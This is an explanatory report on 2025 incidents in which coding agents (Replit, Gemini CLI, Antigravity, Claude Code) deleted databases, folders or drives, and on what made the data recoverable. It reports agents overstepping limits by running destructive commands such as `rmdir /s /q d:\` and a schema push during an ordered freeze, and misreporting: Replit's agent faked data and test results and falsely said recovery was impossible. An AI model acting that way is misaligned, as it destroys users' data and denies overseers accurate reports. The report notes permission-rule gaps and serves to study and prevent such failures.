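# Deletions by coding agents in 2025 and what they show about recoverability

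## What it means for deleted data to be recoverable

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop, with the permissions its user or platform gives it. Programmers use these agents to write and maintain software, and people who cannot program use them to build whole applications. In 2025, several users reported that an agent had deleted a live database or their personal files, in some cases after they had told it to change nothing. Only some of them got their data back.

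These cases have two competing explanations, environment design and intent. Environment design is the set of choices about the permissions, separation of systems, confirmation steps and backups within which an agent works. Intent is what the agent was aiming at, as far as can be inferred from its actions and logs. If environment design determines how much harm is done, companies can limit the harm with narrower permissions and better backups, but if intent does, they also need models that behave differently.

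### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text. A program around the model sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools, one of which usually runs shell commands. The model replies with a tool request that contains an exact command. The program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next request. A user who asks to have a login page fixed may set off dozens of commands this way without typing any of them. A destructive action is a command that deletes or overwrites data or infrastructure, and it looks much like any other command. For example, `rm -r` removes a folder, and `DROP TABLE` removes a table from a database.

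When the model requests a command, the program can refuse to run it. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program, rather than the model, enforces permission rules. Text in a prompt or a project's instruction file influences what the model attempts but doesn't change what the program will run. An instruction such as "Change nothing" therefore won't stop a command if the model fails to follow it and no permission rule blocks the command. With a deny rule on commands that begin with `rm`, the program blocks any matching command, whatever led the model to write it. Deny rules also override any narrower rule that would allow the same command.

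Such rules have gaps because they match the text of a command. Claude Code's rule on `rm` does not catch `rm` when it is called by its full path or inside a second shell, and Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, they apply to a command and every process it starts, regardless of what the command does. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that such limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A database on another machine separately checks the rights of the account that connects to it, so an agent using a read-only account cannot drop a table, however it words the command.

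A confirmation step lets a person review an agent's command before it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or access the network. This helps only if the person reads the command and understands what it will affect, and someone who has approved many harmless commands may not read the next one closely. Users can also have a second model do the review or turn the prompts off. Anthropic advises turning them off only in isolated environments where the agent cannot do damage.

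An agent's reach is everything its credentials and tools allow it to change, including any backups. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code has only the permissions the user grants. Users can easily grant more than they realise, because a program started from a user's terminal normally runs with that user's rights and can read any password saved in a file the user can open.

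### Production, staging and development copies

Software teams usually keep more than one copy of a system. The production system is the live one, with the data that real users depend on. Developers try out new code on a development copy, often on a laptop and with invented data. Many teams also keep a staging copy, which resembles production closely enough for a final test before a release.

If an agent empties a development database, a developer can usually rebuild it from a script. The same command run on the production database deletes customers' records. Often a single setting, the database's address and password, determines which database the command affects. A production password left in a development folder gives the agent access to the production system, so the two databases are effectively separate only if the agent's credentials open just one of them.

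### What can bring deleted data back

Version control keeps the history of a project's files. According to the handbook of Git, the most widely used version control system, users can almost always recover work they have committed (saved to the history), even from a branch they later deleted. Work they never committed is probably gone. Version control protects source code against bad edits but does little for databases, because teams rarely commit their contents. Git stores the history in a hidden folder inside the project. If the whole project folder is deleted, the history is lost too, unless the user has sent a copy to another machine.

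When people delete files through the desktop, a recycle bin keeps the files so they can be restored. Coding agents mostly work through the command line, which doesn't offer that protection. Microsoft's *How to bypass the Recycle Bin when deleting files* lists the `DEL` command as one way around the bin, and files on a network drive skip it too. Microsoft's reference page for `DEL` warns that users cannot retrieve a file they have deleted with it, and describes an option, `/q`, that suppresses the confirmation prompt. Specialist software can sometimes read the remains of a deleted file before new data overwrites them, but this is unreliable.

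Online services often build a similar delay into their code. Under soft deletion, the service marks a record as deleted and hides it from users, but administrators can restore it until the delay ends. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on running large systems, lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays. In Google's experience, people report or detect most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days. This delay is one kind of retention window, the period for which someone keeps old versions or backups.

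Soft deletion protects against mistakes made through the application. An agent that sends `DROP TABLE` straight to the database bypasses the application, so no record is marked as deleted. Human programmers bypass soft deletion too. Google traces its most devastating sudden deletions to developers who did not know the existing code and were working on the parts that delete data. A cloud provider can add a second delay inside the storage system, which Google calls lazy deletion. The customer's application can no longer access the data, but the provider keeps it for up to a few weeks. A customer who doesn't know about this delay may conclude that the data is gone.

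A snapshot is a copy of a whole database or disk at one moment. Google suggests keeping a few days of snapshots, taken several hours apart, for quick restoration after a software fault. The latest snapshot lacks anything users wrote after it was taken. Some platforms store snapshots under the same account as the database, or delete them along with it, so one command can destroy both.

Point-in-time recovery can restore most of the changes made between snapshots. *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, from the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, describes the method. The server records every change in a log. An administrator makes one full copy, called the base backup, and archives the log from then on. To recover the database, she restores the base backup and replays the log up to the moment she chooses. In the manual's example, someone drops a critical table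 at 5:15 on Tuesday evening, notices at noon on Wednesday, and restores the database to its state at 5:14 on Tuesday.

The method can only restore everything that one server manages at once, so a plain restore to 5:14 also discards the legitimate changes users made between Tuesday evening and Wednesday noon. An administrator who has time can avoid this by restoring to a second server and copying over only the affected table. PostgreSQL also needs an unbroken log that reaches back to the base backup. If a deletion also destroys the server's disk, any changes the server had not yet archived are lost.

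Replicas are live copies that follow every change in the main database. They protect against a fire in one building, but they also copy a mistaken deletion, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. Many companies run replicas and regard them as better than backups, a view Google warns against.

In *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) advise administrators choosing a site for off-site backups to consider how likely the same disaster is to strike both that site and the main one. An article in ACM Queue recommends more generally that people isolate copies in different failure domains, so that some survive any foreseeable disaster. Distance separates failure domains when the danger is a flood, but a backup on another continent still shares a failure domain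 with the production database if an agent can delete both with one password. Separate credentials would prevent this, and so would keeping the backup on a disconnected disk, even one in the next room.

Backups can also turn out to be empty or unreadable. Swanson and colleagues say administrators should test backup tapes regularly, and Google holds that a team can know its recent data is recoverable only by actually recovering it. When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011, its engineers had already simulated such a restore many times. They recovered more than 99% of the data from tape before their estimated completion time.

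### Reversible, recoverable and recovered

An action is reversible if the system itself can undo it, such as moving a file to the recycle bin. Data is recoverable if someone could restore it from a copy or history that still exists, even if no one knows about that copy or history. Data is recovered once someone has restored it.

Data can be recoverable for days before anyone recovers it. Google describes an email provider whose users lost access to their mail for over a week. The provider then announced that the old messages and contacts were gone, apparently because it had no usable backup. Several days later, it announced that it could recover them. The data had been recoverable the whole time, but many users had already given up and moved to other accounts. An early announcement that data is gone, whether from a company or from the agent that ran the command, therefore doesn't prove that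 no copy survives.

### Recovery point and recovery time

People can lose work and time even when a restore succeeds, and contingency planners measure the two losses separately. Swanson and colleagues define the recovery point objective as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given the most recent backup. They define the recovery time objective as the longest that a system can remain unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. Planners set both targets in advance. In an actual incident, the recovery point is the moment to which people can restore the data, and the recovery time is how long the system stays unusable before they have restored it.

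Suppose a company backs up its database at 02:00 each night, an agent deletes the database at 16:00, and engineers have the service running again at 22:00. The recovery point is 02:00, so the company loses 14 hours of work. The recovery time is 6 hours. Staff may need more hours to re-enter the day's orders, and Swanson and colleagues tell planners to count this time as part of the total downtime the organisation can tolerate. If the company had archived its database log every minute, it would have lost only about a minute of work. The outage might have been just as long, because the server would have had to replay the day's log before anyone could use it.

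Deleted data can become unrecoverable before anyone notices it is missing. Say an agent deletes a single table at 16:00, nobody notices until the next morning, and the company keeps only its latest nightly backup. At 02:00 a new backup without the table replaces the old one, which held the last copy. If the company kept each backup for a week, it could still restore the table.

### Against an instruction and beyond an instruction

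Users report two kinds of unwanted deletion. In the first, the agent deletes data after the user has forbidden it, for instance by telling it to make no changes without approval. In the second, the user neither requested the deletion nor ruled it out. For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent might reset the live database because it mistook it for the test database.

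When an agent deletes data against an instruction, a written prohibition has failed as a safeguard. This raises a question about the model, because it had an explicit instruction to follow. When an agent deletes more than it was asked to, there may have been no such instruction, and often the agent misjudged what a command would affect. Neither kind of deletion establishes intent, because a model can break a prohibition after misreading its scope, and can exceed a request even when its logs show that it had identified the data as valuable. The distinction does not affect recovery, since the same command leaves the same copies behind in either case.

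AI alignment researchers call a situation "low stakes" when no small number of an AI's decisions matters much. People can tolerate individual mistakes in such situations because they can observe them and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. Backups can determine whether a single decision to delete data is low stakes. A company with a recent backup that the agent can't reach may lose an afternoon, while a company without one may lose its records.

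A headline about a deleted database therefore leaves out important details: what the agent could reach, what copy survived, who knew of it at the time, and what the owner lost for good.

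## The Replit case: a production database deleted and restored

Replit is a Californian company with a website where users describe the app they want, and a coding agent writes the code, sets up a database and puts the app online. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people running software businesses, was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. The agent deleted the database during a freeze on changes that he had ordered and told him that nobody could restore it, but he was able to restore it.

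Most of what is public about the case comes from Lemkin, through his posts on X, his screenshots of the agent's messages, and a later article on SaaStr's website. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. It also doubted that "production" was the right word for a project he had built in days to test the tool.

### Nine days and a freeze

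TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the fourth day of the project to 13 July and the eighth to 17 July. Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day, which was therefore 18 July. He had enjoyed the first week. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he ran up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan, and wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

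On the eighth day Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreporting a test's results. He later said it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The agent ran on Anthropic's models. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin had switched from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4, apparently because of cost and performance.

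Lemkin had ordered what he called a code and action freeze. The project's instruction file, `replit.md`, also told the agent to show every proposed change first and to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", a rule that covered the deletion. SaaStr reports that the agent ignored instructions during freezes, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But The Register reports that Lemkin mentioned the eleven warnings in a video about the agent's other errors, including the fictional people, so some or all of them may have been about invented data.

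### The command and its effect

When Lemkin returned to the project, the agent told him that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared the data since his last session. After he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without his permission.

The first two words of the command run a script saved in the project under the name that follows. This script probably called the push command of Drizzle, a tool that connects an app's code to its database, since the agent mentioned Drizzle's output. A push command changes the database to match the schema, the description of tables and columns in the app's code. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, from Prisma, which makes a similar tool, warns that such commands delete any data that no longer matches the schema. The makers of these tools intend the commands for development databases.

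According to PC Gamer's *I destroyed months of your work in seconds, says AI coding tool*, the agent told Lemkin that the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. It said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, figures that SaaStr repeats.

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes messages in which the agent wrote that it ran the push because the database already appeared empty, and that it thought the push was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". Either something else had already emptied the database, or the push emptied it and the agent gave the events in the wrong order. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, but the claim that this command did it rests on the agent's own account.

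### The rollback that worked

Replit's rollback function returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the app. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database and that the rollback function did not cover databases, but he found that the rollback did work. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his post with the date 18 July, while The Register gives 19 July. He therefore had the data back within about a day of discovering the loss.

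Reports differ on who restored the database. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company interview with Masad that credits Replit with the recovery. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback function himself.

### How an emptied database could come back

Two months earlier, the rollback might not have helped, because Replit could return an app's code to an earlier version using Git, but not its database. In release notes of 16 May 2025, Replit (2025) announced a "time travel" feature for moving through a project's history. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains how the new history included the database. Soto wrote it for Neon, the company whose PostgreSQL service held the databases that Replit's agent created.

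Neon uses copy-on-write storage, which writes a changed block of data to a new place instead of overwriting the old block, as ordinary storage does. When an agent drops a table, the current version of the database no longer contains it, but the older blocks with its rows remain in storage.

Because the old blocks remain, Neon can create a branch, a second database that starts from the state of the first at a chosen moment. The branch points to the blocks that were current at that moment instead of copying them, so Neon can create it almost instantly. If someone then changes a record in the branch, Neon stores the changed block for the branch alone, and the original database stays as it was.

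Suppose Replit saves a checkpoint at 15:00 on Thursday, the agent empties the tables at 22:00, and the owner notices on Friday morning. A restore then takes these steps:

1. The owner clicks "Preview" on the Thursday checkpoint, and Replit asks Neon for a branch at exactly 15:00.
2. Neon starts a temporary server for the branch, and Replit connects a preview of the app to it.
3. Replit loads the code from the same moment, along with what the agent had in its memory then.
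4. The owner opens the preview and checks that the records are there. The damaged database stays untouched in the meantime.
5. If she chooses to roll back, Replit promotes the branch, which means that the branch replaces the current database.

The recovery point in this example is 15:00 on Thursday, for the code as well as the data.

The agent was wrong that replacing the tables with empty ones made the deletion permanent in this kind of database. Neon keeps the history in its storage system, underneath the database that receives the commands, so an agent with only the database password can drop every table without deleting that history.

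Soto says the history is typically kept for up to seven days. If that limit applied to Lemkin's database, he had until about 25 July to restore it. If he had believed the agent and spent the next week rebuilding the contact list, he could have lost the old rows permanently.

Lemkin and Masad did not mention Neon in the statements that the press quoted, so we can only infer that this mechanism restored the data, but the circumstances strongly support that inference. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, with Replit's own database, and Replit hosted its development databases on Neon until December 2025. He said the rollback worked, and by then the rollback used Neon's branches. Masad spoke of backups and a one-click restore for a project's whole state, which matches what Soto describes.

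### Why the agent could reach live records

Replit gave each app a single database. The agent used it while building, and customers' data went into it once the app was online. Replit acknowledged that this made it hard to test and deploy updates safely, in an announcement carried by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit originally used one database because it made changes simpler. A developer who added a column didn't have to add it to a second database.

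Lemkin did not know that the preview and the live app used the same database. SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest problem in the case and accepts some of the blame, because its team never imagined such a setup. Replit's position was that customers could have separated the two. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025) that developers previously had to configure this manually. Few people who choose a product because they can't program would know that they needed to do this.

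In May 2025, Replit's *Safe vibe coding* had already announced an operating-system sandbox to stop the agent from accidentally erasing key files. Limiting which files an agent can change doesn't protect a database that it can still log in to.

Replit also had no setting to block changes during the freeze, so Lemkin's instructions reached the model only as text. On 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. He said the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted this. He also found no guarantee that Replit could run a unit test, a check on one small piece of code, without deleting a database.

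A clear written rule was the only thing protecting the live records, and the model broke it. A model that followed instructions more reliably might have left the data alone. If there had been separate development and production databases, and the agent had only the development password, the same command would have emptied a test database.

### A false statement about recovery

Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr also reports that the agent could not consult Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. The agent still answered Lemkin's question confidently, and SaaStr says the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

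Lemkin called the statement a lie. To lie, the agent would have needed some indication that a rollback could restore the database, and the published messages don't show that it had one. Its answer was also nearly true of an older version of the product, since Replit's history covered only code until May. A model trained mostly on text from before that month could easily have described the older product, though no one has established that this happened. The fake reports of the previous day are better evidence of concealment, because in them the agent misreported its own work.

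Replit's public quick-start guide correctly said that a rollback reverts database changes along with the code. The Stack found this passage and blamed Lemkin for not reading the manual. Lemkin partly agreed, telling Fortune that if he had known then what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong. Many customers in his place would have asked the agent, since Replit sells it as the part of the product that can explain how the rest works.

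Several publications repeated the false statement as fact. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Analytics India Magazine reported that the operation could not be reversed and cited the agent's logs as confirmation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described a deletion "without warning or rollback", even though the article was about a fix that Replit began rolling out only after Lemkin had his data back. A count of permanent losses based on press reports could therefore include this one by mistake.

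### What the confession is worth

The agent's confession made the case famous. In a list headed "how this happened", it wrote that it saw empty database queries, "panicked instead of thinking", ignored the order to change nothing and ran a destructive command without asking. Many reports repeated panic as the cause, as does SaaStr's own article, which puts the word in quotation marks.

Lemkin drew out much of this with leading questions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent said yes, in nearly the same words. He also had it write an apology email and score its own behaviour, which it rated 95 out of 100 as a catastrophe.

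A more basic objection is that a language model can't reliably report why it acted. When Lemkin asked for reasons, the program around the model sent it the conversation so far, and the model wrote a plausible next message, which it could do without any record of what had produced the earlier command. A person who read the same transcript could have written much the same confession, because people who break things in a hurry often say they panicked. Torsten Volk, an analyst, similarly told TechTarget that a model just predicts what "sounds right".

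Other evidence confirms some of the agent's statements and contradicts others. Masad confirmed that it had deleted production data, and Lemkin's account supports its admission that it broke the freeze. Its claims that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions were false. So was its claim to have destroyed "months of work", since the project was nine days old. No one can check its claim that it panicked in this way, and its errors about the project's age and backups make its account of its own motives unreliable.

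The agent's messages also allow a less dramatic reading, in which it broke a rule while trying to fix a fault. An agent that finds a database empty might push the schema again to repair it, and this one wrote that it thought the operation was safe. But that statement comes from the same confession as its claim that it panicked, so it deserves little more trust. The agent's quotation from `replit.md` shows that it had the text of the rule when it confessed, but not that the rule was in its context when it wrote the command.

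### Replit's safeguards, then and in 2026

On 20 July, Masad publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". He also promised staging environments, a fix for the agent's missing documentation, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, which Replit launched as Plan Mode. SaaStr welcomed Plan Mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. In a follow-up that month, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, Replit said it had also improved the agent's ability to look things up in the documentation before answering.

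Replit's strongest assurance came from the spokesperson who told The Cyber Express that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". In its 2026 documentation, the company repeats the restriction, stating that every app works with two databases and that the agent can edit only the development one. For most apps, the agent can also view live data through a read-only replica.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When the owner publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any structural changes in the development database to the production database. If the agent removed a column during development, publishing can remove it from the live database, along with everything customers stored in it. Replit says it flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. The last safeguard is the owner's approval, and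 the owner may not know what dropping a column means.

Owners can also undo the separation between the development and production databases. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user finds having two databases annoying during active development. Others suggest giving the live app the address and password of the development database, or asking the agent to write a script that pushes development data to production. One reports that this works, at least on Neon. Replit's restriction also doesn't cover databases that customers connect from other companies, and the spokesperson told developers to set their own permissions for those.

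Recovery works differently now. On 4 December 2025, Replit began hosting new development databases on its own infrastructure, but in 2026 it still described production databases as running on Neon. Checkpoints still include the development database. In May 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* said that a rollback restored the database only if the user ticked a box. Later instructions in Replit's *Data recovery* list the development database among the things that every checkpoint rollback restores.

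A checkpoint rollback no longer affects the production database. The owner of a live app has to use point-in-time recovery to restore its data, which Replit turns on by default with a seven-day window. Owners on any plan can shorten the window to six hours or turn recovery off, and those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. They can also schedule daily backups. If someone deletes the whole production database, Replit's support staff can restore it for up to seven days afterward. An owner who lost live records and remembered Lemkin's story might try a rollback, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the records were permanently lost.

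### The missing postmortem and the final loss

Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reported, a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit does not appear to have published one. Its July follow-up describes new features, and the Fast Company interview, billed as an account of what really happened, is a journalist's article. No public log shows which command emptied the tables or what was in the model's context when it wrote that command.

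No account of the case mentions records that stayed missing after the rollback. SaaStr calls the recovery successful. Lemkin may have lost the changes he and the agent made after the checkpoint he chose, but he has not described any loss. He resumed work on the app on 19 July.

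## Personal files deleted where no backup was built in

Lemkin got his database back because Replit automatically kept old versions of it. People who run a coding agent on their own computer usually have no old versions of their files unless they have set up a backup. In the second half of 2025, users of Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity and of Anthropic's Claude Code reported that agents had wiped folders or whole drives. The files in the first case to draw attention were later found.

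### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that runs in a text terminal. Anuraag Gupta tried it on a Windows computer in July 2025 to compare it with Claude Code. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) identifies him as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and quotes him calling himself a "curious PM" rather than a developer.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into `anuraag_xyz project`. The agent found that it could not rename the folder it was in, so it ran `mkdir` to create a new one next to it. Then it ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` means every file and `..` means the folder one level up. Gupta could not find the new folder, and when he asked the agent to undo the move, it could not find the files. It wrote "I have lost your data" and called the failure irreversible.

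WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, both reported a permanent deletion. But Gupta appears to have withdrawn the claim. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, quotes a later message from Gupta on GitHub, in a discussion copied on the site frontpage. Gupta wrote that he had found the files "in the C:\ root upon a deeper search", meaning at the top of his main drive, and apologised for the alarm. If the quotation is accurate, the agent misplaced the files but did not delete any.

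Like Replit's agent, Gemini CLI had wrongly told its user that his data was gone. The transcript suggests that it made this mistake because it could not look at the top of the C: drive. The agent wrote that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. Such restrictions limit the damage an agent can do, but they also limit what it can find out afterwards. The agent had grounds to report only that it could not find the files.

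### How three files could become one

Gupta's explanation of the supposed loss spread further than his correction. Suppose a folder holds `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`. An agent tries to create a folder called `archive`, doesn't notice that the command failed, and tries to move the files there.

1. The agent runs `move a.txt ..\archive`. No folder has that name, so Windows takes `archive` as a new name for the file. One level up, there is now a file called `archive` with the contents of `a.txt`.
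2. The agent runs `move b.txt ..\archive`. Windows gives `b.txt` the same name, and it replaces the existing file. The contents of `a.txt` are gone.
3. The agent runs `move c.txt ..\archive`, which replaces the contents of `b.txt` in the same way.

The user is left with one file, which has the contents of `c.txt`, an unfamiliar name and no extension.

Step 1 describes real behaviour. `move` renames a file when the target is not an existing folder, according to tldr's *move*, a short community guide to the command. Gupta's analysis cited Microsoft's documentation for this, but Microsoft does not describe it on its page for `move`. Microsoft says there that the command prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless a batch script runs it or the user adds `/y`. Steps 2 and 3 therefore destroy data only if something has suppressed the prompt.

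The theory also fits poorly with the command that Gemini CLI actually ran, a single `move` with a wildcard. According to the built-in Windows help text, reproduced on CodeProject, users can give a new file name only when moving one file. In the discussion on frontpage, two commenters write that a wildcard move to a missing folder stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third writes that Windows creates the folder instead. Under either account, the files would not overwrite each other. Overwriting should also have left a file called `anuraag_xyz project`, but a commenter who examined the output found none.

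These objections may not apply if the agent's commands ran in PowerShell, a newer Windows shell in which `move` runs a different command. The AI Incident Database describes Gupta's log as a PowerShell conversation, but the agent itself may have used another shell.

The log, as commenters quote it, shows the request, the commands and the agent's failed search. It does not show that `mkdir` failed, only that the agent thought it "likely failed silently". Gupta based his analysis on that guess, but noted that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands, had used AI to help write the explanation and welcomed corrections from experts. WinBuzzer then reported as fact that `mkdir` had failed.

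One commenter suggested instead that `mkdir` had worked but created the folder somewhere else, because `..` pointed to a different place than the agent assumed. This fits better with files appearing at the top of the C: drive, although nobody in the discussion established which path the commands had used.

### Reading after every write

Gupta's proposed remedy would have helped under either explanation. WinBuzzer reports that he faulted the agent for never making a read-after-write check. In such a check, the agent reads the result of every command that changes something and continues only if the result is as expected. After `mkdir`, it would list the parent folder, and if the new folder wasn't there, it would stop with all the files still in their original place.

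A simpler check is to read the exit code, the number a command returns to report success or failure. This would catch a `mkdir` that failed, but not one that created a folder in the wrong place, since that command succeeds.

Checking that files have arrived limits a loss most when the agent works in small steps. If it moves one file and checks the destination before moving the next, it can misplace only that file. It could also copy all the files and compare the copies with the originals before deleting the originals. This takes more time and disk space but leaves a complete set of files at every stage.

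An agent has to check what a deletion command will remove before running it, because afterwards the data is gone. It can do this by printing the full path the command will act on and listing what is there. In the Antigravity case, this would have shown a whole drive where the agent expected a folder of temporary files.

### Antigravity and the D: drive

Google announced Antigravity, a programming environment built around coding agents, on 18 November 2025. Nine days later, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), its agent emptied a user's D: drive. The user was a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who asked reporters to call him Tassos M. In The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he said that he was not a developer and knew only a bit of web programming. He wanted an app for rating photographs and sorting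 them into folders by rating.

The agent was trying to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files that software can usually recreate. The AI Incident Database gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. `rmdir` removes a folder. Microsoft explains that `/s` also deletes everything inside it and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The path `d:\` is the top level of the drive. A correct command could have been the same except for a longer path, as in `rmdir /s /q d:\photo-app\cache`.

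The agent told Tassos that the command had "incorrectly targeted the root" of the drive, which describes the error but doesn't explain it. Reports of similar deletions attribute them to errors with quotation marks. A Windows path that contains spaces needs quotation marks, and agents often put one command inside another, which requires quotation marks within quotation marks. Many programs mark the inner ones with a backslash, but the Windows Command Prompt does not read a backslash that way. A path that is only a backslash means the root of the current drive, so a badly quoted command can delete the contents of the drive instead of a folder.

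*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum about a wiped C: drive, quotes an Antigravity agent that attributed the loss to this kind of command, `rmdir /s /q \`. As with the Replit confession, the diagnosis is the agent's own, and the post includes no independent check of it. The command in Tassos's case names the drive, so his agent may have made a different mistake.

#### Turbo mode

Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without user input. If Antigravity had asked him first, he would have seen `d:\` in the command. Even if he didn't know what `rmdir` does, he might have wondered why a command to clear a cache included the name of his drive.

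Windows would normally have asked for confirmation too. Without `/q`, `rmdir /s` displays "Are you sure (Y/N)?" and waits for an answer, as Ribbit App Development's *rd/rmdir* shows. Agents have a practical reason to add `/q`, because a command that waits for input can stall an automated task. Ribbit App Development recommends the option in batch files for the same reason. With Turbo mode on and `/q` in the command, no one had a chance to stop the deletion.

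Tassos accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool, but argued on Reddit that the company was also responsible for designing it with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands".

#### The recycle bin and recovery software

The recycle bin works by moving deleted files to a hidden folder. Like other command-line deletions, `rmdir` skips that step and removes the files from the drive's index.

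Tassos needed recovery software because the deletion bypassed the bin. The Register presents the bypass as the reason that recovery was impossible, but it doesn't explain why the software would fail. Such software depends on the remains of deleted files, and on a solid-state drive there may be none. After a deletion, the operating system sends the drive a TRIM command, which identifies the blocks that are no longer needed. The drive can then clear them, often before anyone has started a recovery program.

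Tassos said his recovery attempts had largely failed. Neither The Register nor the AI Incident Database gives a technical reason or the type of drive. TRIM would be a likely cause if the D: drive was solid-state. New files written after the deletion could also have overwritten some of the old ones.

He lost much less than the headlines suggested. He said on Reddit that most of the deleted files were already on another drive, The Register reports. Those files were recoverable only because he had copied them himself.

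#### Google's responses

Google told The Register that it was "actively investigating" Tassos's case but did not comment on whether such agents have a wider problem. The AI Incident Database entry, created four months after the deletion, contains no findings from the investigation.

Other Antigravity users said on Reddit that the agent had wiped parts of their projects. On Google's forum, *Claude deleted my one week work!* (Saw_Moe) quoted an agent's admission that it had deleted a web app's entire source code with `rd /s /q`, a shorter name for the same command. A reply on the forum apologised, promised an internal investigation and recommended filing a bug report. In May 2026, Google announced a transition from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI (Lyalin, *An important update*).

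### Claude Code and the home directory

On macOS and Linux, a user's documents, settings and saved passwords are mostly in one folder, the home directory, which users can type as `~`. Three reports from late 2025 describe Claude Code deleting home directories or every file the user owned. Two are issues on Claude Code's public bug tracker, and Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* summarises all three. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising the danger.

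Mike Wolak filed the earliest report, on 21 October. He was using Linux inside Windows when Claude Code ran `rm -rf` starting at the top of the file system. The command deletes folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. His logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for folders such as `/bin` and `/boot`, which Linux blocked the agent from deleting because they belonged to the administrator. The agent deleted Wolak's own files because it was running under his user account. The permissions protected only the operating system, which he could have reinstalled.

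Wolak had left Claude Code's permission prompts on, and he approved the command. Docker attributes the failure to the permission system, which did not detect beforehand that the shell would expand the command into something destructive. A person reading a command sees it before the shell replaces abbreviations and wildcards with real paths, so the command can affect far more files than its text suggests.

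An issue from 28 November describes how Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced `~` with the path of the home directory before `rm` started, so `rm` deleted the home directory. The agent could have avoided this by quoting the `~` or by writing `./~`, which means the item called `~` in the current folder. A user who knew about the stray folder might well have approved `rm -rf ~`.

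The most widely discussed case followed on 8 December. A Reddit user called LovesWorkin had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, gives the command as `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items look like ordinary project folders, and the last is the home directory. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the command the next day.

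The command is known from Claude's reading of the user's log, which the user posted, rather than from a published copy of the log itself. This is better evidence than an agent's statement about its motives, because anyone with the log could check it. The extent of the permanent loss is less certain. Docker says TRIM had already cleared the drive and nothing could be recovered, but in the original post the user was still asking whether the damage was reversible. Docker also discusses an option that turns off Claude Code's prompts, but doesn't quote LovesWorkin as saying they used it.

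### Similar reports in 2026

Users continued to report deletions of this kind in 2026, mostly without independent confirmation. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user of the Cursor code editor reported that an agent tried to delete one plug-in folder but began deleting from the top of the D: drive instead. The user's own diagnosis was broken quotation marks. The report is first-hand and dates from June 2026 or later.

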